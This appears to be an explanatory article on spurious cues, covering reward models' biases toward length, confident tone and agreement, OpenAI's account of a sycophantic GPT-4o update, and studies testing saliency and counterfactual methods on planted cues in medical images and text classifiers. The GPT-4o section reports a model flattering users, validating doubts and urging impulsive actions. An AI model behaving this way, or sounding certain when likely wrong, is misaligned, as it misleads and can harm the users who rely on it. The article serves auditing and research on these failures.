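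The table's hedging column shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The last column, for sycophancy, shows how often the model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Loss from hedging (points) | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
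| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the two solutions were about the same length, but it picked the correct one 84 percent of the time when that solution was much longer. A test that used only verbose correct answers would have ranked it first among the five models. The four newer models showed the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues link to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. Some of the newer models' drop in accuracy on longer correct solutions may instead come from mistakes that a small model can introduce when it expands a solution.

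Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, all five models tended to score longer responses higher, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. The newer models therefore do not penalise length everywhere. Some of the longer responses may have been better, and these correlations do not control for correctness. The mathematics test does, but it covers only one kind of task.

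Reports of overconfident language models date back to at least 2023, and Fein and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found reward models were biased against expressed uncertainty. Fein and colleagues ran their own test by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. They wanted a reward model to rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer and a direct incorrect answer. By this standard, a reward model may score a correct answer lower for hedging, as long as it still ranks that answer above an incorrect one.

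The penalty for hedging was often large enough to make a reward model score a direct incorrect answer above a hedged correct one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. On a multiple-choice version of the mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct incorrect one only 26.5 percent of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7 percent of cases. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

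To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. They counted only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, so inability to answer could not explain a switch to the user's wrong answer. Even the best model switched about a quarter of the time. A simple change to the models' internal activations reduced the effects of length and hedging but did not work on sycophancy.

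The order of the answer options listed in a prompt can also affect a reward model's accuracy. Researchers had already studied this effect in language models that generate text, but Fein and colleagues found no earlier work on it in reward models. When the options for mathematics problems appeared in an ordinary sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. Its accuracy did not differ on another benchmark, BigBench. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

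The study also identified a sensitivity to the style of particular language models, this time in reward models rather than in policies. The researchers took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models and measured how probable each response was under ten other models. For each of the ten, they calculated

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other nine models p

where s_m is the log-probability that model m assigns to response y after prompt x, divided by the response's length in bytes. A high value means that the response is unusually typical of model m. If a reward model ignored such styles, its scores should not correlate with this number.

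The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This result is the study's least conclusive, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign more probability to good responses, in which case part of the correlation would reflect quality. Fein and colleagues also did not train policies, so they could not show which of these biases a policy would learn.

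Reward models can also respond to formatting. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, studied features such as bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. In one example, the reward model FsfairX gave a slightly higher score to a long, heavily formatted explanation of autumn leaves that included a made-up "autumn hormone" than to a short, correct one. On the original RewardBench, FsfairX picked the better response 91 percent of the time when that response had more exclamation marks, and 71 percent when it had fewer. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so exclamation marks may not explain the whole gap. Automated searches have found less obvious cues, such as extra spaces and invented quotations.

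### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes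 an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks:

- **Offline evaluations** measured mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- **Expert testers** talked with the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
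- **Safety evaluations** focused mostly on harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- **A/B tests** gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

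The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users rate agreeable responses highly, a more sycophantic model will do well in both training and the A/B tests. Testing a pneumonia classifier on new images from its training hospitals has the same flaw, because the spurious cue still predicts the label there.

The episode also shows a limit of auditing reward models individually. The policy learned from the weighted combination of signals, so a signal that looked acceptable on its own could still worsen the policy's behaviour when combined with the others. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

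### How labels create cues

In medicine, many spurious cues came from the way hospitals collected images and labels, and preference data have the same problem. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it with a causal diagram in which a feature such as length directly affects the annotator's label, in addition to any effect of real quality. Collecting more labels in the same way does not remove this bias, because the new labels share it.

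The strength of a cue can vary widely with the source of the labels. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three datasets validated users' claims. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment.

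Annotators had different roles in each dataset. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open platform, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. The prompts and responses also differed between the datasets, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the annotators' role.

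Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that such data could still teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. Similarly, the outcomes recorded in the 1990s pneumonia data were accurate, but a model could learn the dangerous asthma rule from them.

Labels from AI judges can carry the same cue. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model using rubrics for 20 values selected as likely to favour sycophancy. Rubrics that emphasised a value led to inappropriate agreement on 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for rubrics that emphasised its opposite.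 The gap grew steadily over 1,000 training steps. For 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result shows that a rubric can introduce sycophancy but not how often it does.

### Corrections that reverse a cue

Several attempts to remove a length bias have overcorrected, including the one that led newer models to penalize verbosity. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, while accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, close to chance. On RLCD, the same procedure only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

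The pneumonia experiments by Zech and colleagues are a partial parallel to balancing length in preference data. Equalising pneumonia rates at the two hospitals removed the advantage of recognising the hospital, but that meant balancing a single known variable. Length is tied to many other features, including how much a response covers, so balancing it can also discard useful information.

Shinoda and colleagues tested a correction that estimates how a reward model's score changes with response length and subtracts that effect. They applied it to FsfairX on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. Before the correction, FsfairX was right 88 percent of the time when the correct response had the more elaborate style, and 50 percent when it had the plainer one. After the correction, its accuracy was 60 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second.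 Overall accuracy stayed at 71 percent, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the reversal.

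## Saliency methods tested against planted cues

Heatmaps helped expose several cues that medical classifiers relied on, including the ink beside moles and the markers on DeGrave's COVID-19 X-rays. But nobody knows everything a real classifier relies on, so researchers can't measure from these cases how often heatmaps miss a cue or highlight a harmless one. They therefore plant a cue by adding a mark to the training images of one class. They confirm that the trained model depends on the mark, then check whether a saliency method highlights it.

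### How the methods assign credit

The simplest saliency method uses the input gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. The heatmap usually shows the absolute value of this rate, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, where f is the output and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Another variant, Guided Backpropagation, passes only positive signals backwards through the network.

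A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Suppose that a classifier's score for pneumonia is

f = min(1, 0.5 × opacity + 1 × tag)

where opacity is cloudiness in the lung, tag is a hospital's mark, and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). An image with both features gets the maximum score of 1. Fading either feature slightly would leave the score at 1, so both gradients are zero.

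Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, such as an all-black image, and turning it into the real image in small steps. The credit for pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x)

where b is the baseline. In the example, the baseline has neither feature and both increase together. The score rises until they reach two-thirds of their full values, then stays flat. Opacity therefore gets a credit of 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33, and the tag gets 1 × 2/3 = 0.67. The credits add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. The choice of baseline matters, because a pixel with the same value in both images gets no credit. With an all-black baseline, a black patch gets none even if the model relies on it.

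SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features in every order and averages how much each one changes the score. If opacity comes first, it adds 0.5 and the tag adds the other 0.5. If the tag comes first, it adds 1 and opacity adds nothing. On average, opacity gets 0.25 of the credit and the tag gets 0.75. An image has too many pixels to try every order, so practical versions take samples or treat patches of pixels as single features. LIME, a related method, hides random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the score.

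Grad-CAM takes a stack of coarse grids from a later layer of an image classifier, each responding to different patterns in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's cells. It then adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and stretches the result to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap shows broad areas and little fine detail.

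In the example, the three methods gave the tag credit of 0, 0.67 and 0.75. Each number is correct under its method's own definition of credit, so comparing heatmaps cannot show which one to trust.

### Tags, stripes and blur in X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in three sets of images: hand X-rays, which models sorted into five stages of bone development; knee X-rays, which models graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The researchers call the blurred background non-visible. Each cue appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

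To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had not placed in the class the cue marked. They measured how often the model then switched to that class and called this rate the spurious score. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The researchers then compared heatmaps using a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1:

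- **Detection** compares a reliant model's heatmap for an image containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that credits only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the heatmaps of a reliant model and a normal model for images without the cue. A high score means that the reliant model looks normal, so an auditor would get no warning.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' heatmaps for images containing the cue. A high score means that a normal model can look reliant. In a variant, the researchers compared the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

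The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| Cue and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
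| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the model did not, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of reliance. With input gradients, the similarity to the ideal heatmap was 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for normal models. For the dog photographs, the similarity was higher for normal models, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. The methods did worse on the blur, where the heatmaps barely resembled the ideal one even when the model relied on the blur.

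Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps give no warning of an unknown tag or stripe, but their own scale does not support this for most of the methods. On that scale, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the reliant and normal models produced visibly different heatmaps even for images without a tag. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, came close to high similarity.

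The low scores do not show that the heatmaps would alert anyone, either. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might produce heatmaps that differ just as much, and the paper's tables do not include that comparison. An auditor also has only the model under examination, with no normal version to compare it with. The researchers' user study is better evidence of whether the heatmaps would alert someone.

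The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. A third set saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the models' predictions.

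Blinded participants gave the cue-reliant models a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation, compared with 4 in the control group. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the models. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave normal models a median of 4, so the heatmaps may have conveyed some useful information. Among participants who knew about possible cues, only those who saw TCAV results rejected the cue-reliant models, giving them a median of 2, while the median with SmoothGrad stayed at 3.

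TCAV can only test concepts that the user thinks of in advance. In the hand X-rays, it revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. Tests of ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### Two more favourable verdicts

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, had more success with chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and planted a cue in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the positive images. The cue was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion as the training images. AUC rose with that proportion to almost 1, so the most contaminated models would have looked best in ordinary testing.

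The researchers tested five methods on a standard network: SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a heatmap for each disease and predicts from the heatmaps alone. For each method, they measured what share of the cue's pixels fell within the highest-scoring 10 percent of the heatmap, using only images where the cue changed the model's prediction.

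SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because SHAP assigned credit to patches of the image, and a small tag is more likely than a long line to fit inside a patch. Attri-Net was the only method that showed the lines in a form people could recognise, but it is a type of classifier, so an auditor cannot apply it to a model that has already been trained. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the cue to a similar degree whether or not the model relied on it.

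Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human viewer with a second classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used heatmaps from 70 models of each kind to train the second classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on heatmaps from the other 60 models. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

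With integrated gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. On the second dataset, it stayed above 0.98 even for images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes. A person would see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps, so they evidently contained information about the cue that people could not read.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the similarity scores that Adebayo's team had used. On the cause-for-concern measure, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996, slightly higher than the 0.991 for ideal heatmaps that credited exactly the right feature. On the Explainer Divergence Score, the noise scored 0.51 and the ideal heatmaps 0.82. Adebayo's team, by contrast, had estimated the similarity of two random images at almost zero. The similarity index is sensitive to scale, so the two teams may have scaled their images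 differently. If so, a fixed cut-off for "weak" or "high" similarity does not carry over from one study to another.

### Why the verdicts differ

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Sun's measure requires the auditor to know which pixels contain the cue, so it resembles Adebayo's detection measure. Heatmaps also did fairly well on that measure for the tag. Both teams found that Guided Backpropagation highlights cues that a model does not use. Sun's conclusion is more positive partly because Sun's team tested SHAP and Attri-Net, which Adebayo's team did not.

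In the Explainer Divergence Score's apparent test of unknown cues, the second classifier had learned from 140 models labelled as reliant or normal for the same cue. An auditor who has a single model and doesn't suspect a particular cue has no such labelled set. To use this approach on reward models, a developer would have to train many of them with and without a particular cue, and the classifier might then fail to recognise a different cue.

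Whether people can see the cue matters too. Sun's cues were all visible, and Adebayo's methods worked much better on the tag than on the blur. In Cardozo's first dataset, the score was also lowest for the random noise, which covered the whole image.

For an auditor who already suspects a visible cue, SHAP has the best record of the methods that work on an existing image classifier. The auditor could also add the cue to ordinary images and see whether the predictions change, which is how Adebayo's team established whether their models relied on the cue. That test is more direct than a heatmap and also measures the size of the effect.

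### Finding the lesion and finding the cue

Many medical evaluations have tested whether heatmaps highlight the part of an image that contains the disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. All eight failed at least one criterion and located abnormalities less well than networks trained for that task.

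One criterion was sensitivity to a model's parameters. A heatmap that reflects what a model has learned should change when researchers replace the learned parameters with random ones. Five of the eight methods failed this test on one dataset, and two failed it on the other. A method that fails can't reliably reveal a cue, because its heatmaps would look much the same for a model that had learned nothing.

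*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) describes similar results from an evaluation of seven methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM came closest to the regions that experts had marked, but all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. In their own work on glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, Sigut and colleagues applied nine methods to 20 networks. The heatmaps often assigned the most importance to the background or to parts of the optic disc that doctors do not consider the most informative.

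When a heatmap misses the lesion in a localisation test, the saliency method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier relies on something else, which is what an auditor needs to know. Even if the heatmap covers the lesion, the classifier may also be responding to a spurious cue in the same pixels, such as their contrast or sharpness. So although localisation tests can show that a method is unreliable, they cannot show how well it finds spurious cues. Planted cues remove much of this ambiguity because the researchers know what the model uses.

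Doctors may also want different things from a saliency map than auditors do. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery on which an AI system had outlined the anatomy. The surgeons rated five kinds of additional information. The saliency map had the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, and a map of the system's certainty had the highest, 4.18. Some surgeons complained that the saliency map showed which parts of the image influenced the system but not how certain its output was. The displays were mock-ups and the surgeons were not asked to find cues, so the survey measures what surgeons find useful rather than whether saliency maps work.

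### Comparing heatmaps across a whole dataset

People usually inspect heatmaps one image at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a statistical alternative called OSCAR, which compares the model under audit with two others. One was trained for the same task on data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, was balanced across the diagnoses, and the other predicts the attribute.

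For every test image, OSCAR divides each model's heatmap into regions and ranks the regions by their average credit. It then takes each region's median rank across the images to produce one ranking per model. If the audited model uses features that reveal a patient's sex, its ranking should resemble the sex-prediction model's. A partial correlation measures this resemblance after removing what the balanced model's ranking explains.

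In one experiment, researchers trained the audited model on 10,000 chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. Nearly all the X-rays showing fluid came from women, and nearly all the others came from men. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another, depending on how the researchers divided the images. As they added more men with fluid and more women without it to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero.

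The experiment also distinguished what a model encodes from what it uses. A simple classifier could predict sex from the audited network's internal features with an AUC of 0.924, but it did almost as well with the balanced network, at 0.909. Similarly, an auditor who can predict a response's length from a reward model's internal state has not shown that length affects the score.

OSCAR can point to regions involved in a cue that people cannot see, but only if the auditor suspects an attribute and has labels for it. It also requires roughly aligned images, so that a region corresponds to the same thing in each one. Written responses are not aligned this way, since the tenth word of one answer has no particular relation to the tenth word of another.

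### Planted words in text classifiers

Saliency methods for text assign credit to tokens. Gradient methods work with a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, because a token has no brightness to adjust as a pixel does. They compute a gradient for each number in the list and must then reduce these gradients to a single value for the token.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested several methods on classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. They added artificial examples that made each training set 20 percent larger. In these examples, special tokens determined the label in one of three ways:

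- **Single token:** one token indicated the label by its presence.
- **Token in context:** the token counted only if another special token was also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens were present, and their order gave the label.

The models learned the planted rules almost perfectly, scoring at least 99.7 percent on test data in which only the rule could predict the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. The researchers could therefore be confident about which tokens mattered. For each method, they measured precision as the share of the planted tokens that it ranked in the top position for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the other rules.

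The table shows precision on short film reviews for BERT, a transformer, and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
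| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient size, the length of the gradient vector, was the best method for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM on rules involving two tokens. Its precision with BERT was at least 0.87 across all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. The precision of integrated gradients also depended heavily on the baseline. For BERT and the single-token rule on long film reviews, it was 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with a mask token and 0.28 with a padding token.

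These differences could mislead a developer who tried only one method. In a review that mentioned Clint Eastwood, gradient size gave "eastwood" the most credit of any token, while LIME and gradient × input gave it the least. A developer who suspected that the classifier responded to famous names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

### Applying token saliency to reward models

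The same calculations work for a reward model, because its score is a single number that depends on the token embeddings. Integrated gradients has a small advantage, because its credits account for the difference between two scores, and a reward score has no meaning on its own. The auditor still has to choose a baseline, and a response made entirely of padding or mask tokens is unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

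The results for BERT may not carry over to reward models. Bastings and colleagues used one training run for each setting and studied only classifiers with two labels. Their planted tokens also determined the label in every artificial example, whereas a cue such as length predicts annotators' choices only weakly. Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the one based on DeBERTa is the most closely related to BERT, and the newer ones use larger language models of a different design.

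A developer could settle this for a particular reward model by repeating the experiment, which means adding a rare token to the preferred response in some training pairs, training a copy of the reward model, and confirming that the token raises scores. The developer could then check which saliency methods rank the token first. A rule that depends on two tokens would make a better test, since several methods that were perfect on single tokens did much worse on pairs of tokens.

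Saliency works best for cues that are particular tokens, such as exclamation marks, bold text or a stock phrase. An auditor might notice that exclamation marks have surprisingly high saliency across many responses and then test them directly. The size of the gradient would not show whether they raised or lowered the score, because it is never negative.

### Why length, tone and agreement have no location

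Saliency methods that score individual tokens can miss a reward model's preference for longer responses, because length is not a property of any single token. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points for every word, whatever the word is. Replacing one word with another doesn't change the word count, so the bonus adds nothing to the gradient for any embedding. Integrated gradients also gives the tokens no credit for the bonus if the baseline has the same number of words as the response.

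A version of SHAP that deletes words would detect the effect of length but split it into a tiny credit for each word. For the mathematics answers that Fein and colleagues used, this reward model would add about 0.34 points for the length of a concise answer (171 words) and 0.95 for that of a verbose one (477 words). If it also gave a bonus of 0.3 points for the word "therefore", SHAP would credit that word with 0.302 points and every other word with 0.002. The heatmap would highlight "therefore", although length contributed about three times as much to the verbose answer's score.

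Tone is sometimes easier to locate. For instance, a saliency method could give negative credit to the words "I'm not entirely sure". But an answer can sound confident just because it lacks such words, and a heatmap can only highlight words that are present. Reward models also score the two responses in a pair separately, so a heatmap of one response cannot show that it benefited from lacking a phrase found in the other. Confidence can also come from sentence structure and word choice throughout a response, much as overall brightness is a property of a whole X-ray. Methods that look inside the model, such as sparse autoencoders, do not need to locate the cue in the text.

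Bastings and colleagues note that saliency scores do not reveal interactions between parts of the input, and agreement between the prompt and the response is such an interaction. If a user suggests that the answer is 12 and the response says 12, a heatmap might highlight both numbers whether the reward model favours agreement or checks that the user's suggestion is correct. To tell the two reward models apart, an auditor could change the user's suggestion to another number and score the same response again.

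## Counterfactual images in medicine

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of a real image, and the two form a counterfactual pair. If an auditor removes a pacemaker from a chest X-ray and leaves everything else as it was, any change in a classifier's output must come from the pacemaker. For a classifier f, the effect of the cue is the average, over many images, of

f(image with the cue) − f(same image without the cue)

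This number has a size and a direction, and it also works for cues that have no location for a heatmap to highlight, such as colour balance.

The hard part of making a counterfactual image is changing one feature while leaving everything else as it was. Winkler and colleagues could photograph a mole with and without ink on the skin. Researchers can't X-ray a patient with and without a pacemaker at the same moment, so they edit the image instead, and a poor edit makes the result unreliable.

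### Hiding the part that matters

The crudest edit is to black out part of the image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid the lungs in chest X-rays to see whether classifiers could still detect five conditions. They made four altered versions of each of 93,203 images from PadChest, a public dataset. Two versions hid the lungs, one by blacking them out along their outline and the other by blacking out a rectangle around them. The other two showed only the lungs or only the rectangle. The researchers trained separate networks on each version and on the full images, then tested every network on all five kinds of image.

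For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, networks trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. Networks trained on images without the rectangle, which lacked much of the chest, also did well on images of the same kind. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia.

A radiology resident with five years of experience tried to diagnose a sample of the same images. The sampled images with the lungs or the rectangle hidden included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask covered only the lungs.

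The networks were evidently using information that a doctor would not, but the test doesn't identify it. Some of it may be legitimate. Fluid collects around the lungs, so a mask that follows their outline closely could leave part of the effusion visible. When the networks trained on full images were given the whole rectangle instead of just the lungs, their AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.91, and Sourget and colleagues suspect that they used something close to the lungs. Those networks had also not been trained on partly black images, which may explain some of the poor result with lungs alone. A network that can classify images without the lungs may still use the lungs when they are visible. Heatmaps for enlarged hearts, for example, sometimes highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker.

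This test can also give a reassuring result when networks rely on a spurious cue. The researchers repeated it on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, looking for glaucoma. Networks trained and tested without the optic disc, which doctors examine for this disease, had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the mask. Those that saw only the disc reached 0.78. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks seem to have treated a larger disc as a sign of glaucoma, although its size alone is not one. Masking could not separate this cue from the real signs because both were inside the relevant region.

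A comparable test for a reward model would hide the prompt and check how often the model still picks the preferred response. A high rate could mean that the model relies on spurious cues, although some bad answers are recognisable without the question.

### Removing and adding an object

An auditor can test a particular cue by editing only that cue in an image. Some edits are easy, such as copying a left-right marker from one X-ray to another. Earlier researchers also added surgical markings and coloured patches to pictures of skin. Removing a pacemaker is harder, because the editor has to fill in the anatomy behind the device and its wires.

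Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, did this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Their method, FastDiME, works as follows:

1. It adds noise to the original X-ray until some of the detail is lost.
2. It estimates what the image would look like without the noise. A classifier trained to recognise pacemakers then indicates which pixel changes would make a pacemaker less likely, while a penalty discourages departures from the original.
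3. It removes a little noise, shifts the image in that direction and repeats the process.
4. Halfway through, it starts to compare its estimate with the original and marks the areas that differ most. From then on, it allows changes only there.

The last step combines the two images as

M × edited image + (1 − M) × original image

where M is 1 in the marked areas and 0 elsewhere. The classifier under audit plays no part in the editing.

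To validate the method, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which they controlled how strongly the cue was correlated with the disease. In the most biased set, every image with the disease contained the cue and no other image did. In the middle set, 75 percent of images with the disease and 25 percent of the others contained it. In the balanced set, half the images in each group did. They then used FastDiME to remove the cue from test images that had it and add it to those that didn't. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of disease. The last column ignores the direction of each change.

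| Disease and cue | Diseased training images with the cue | AUC, test data with the same bias | AUC, balanced test data | Change after removing the cue | Change after adding the cue | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
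| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| Skin cancer, ruler marks | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.19 |
| Skin cancer, ruler marks | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.01 | +0.09 | 0.10 |
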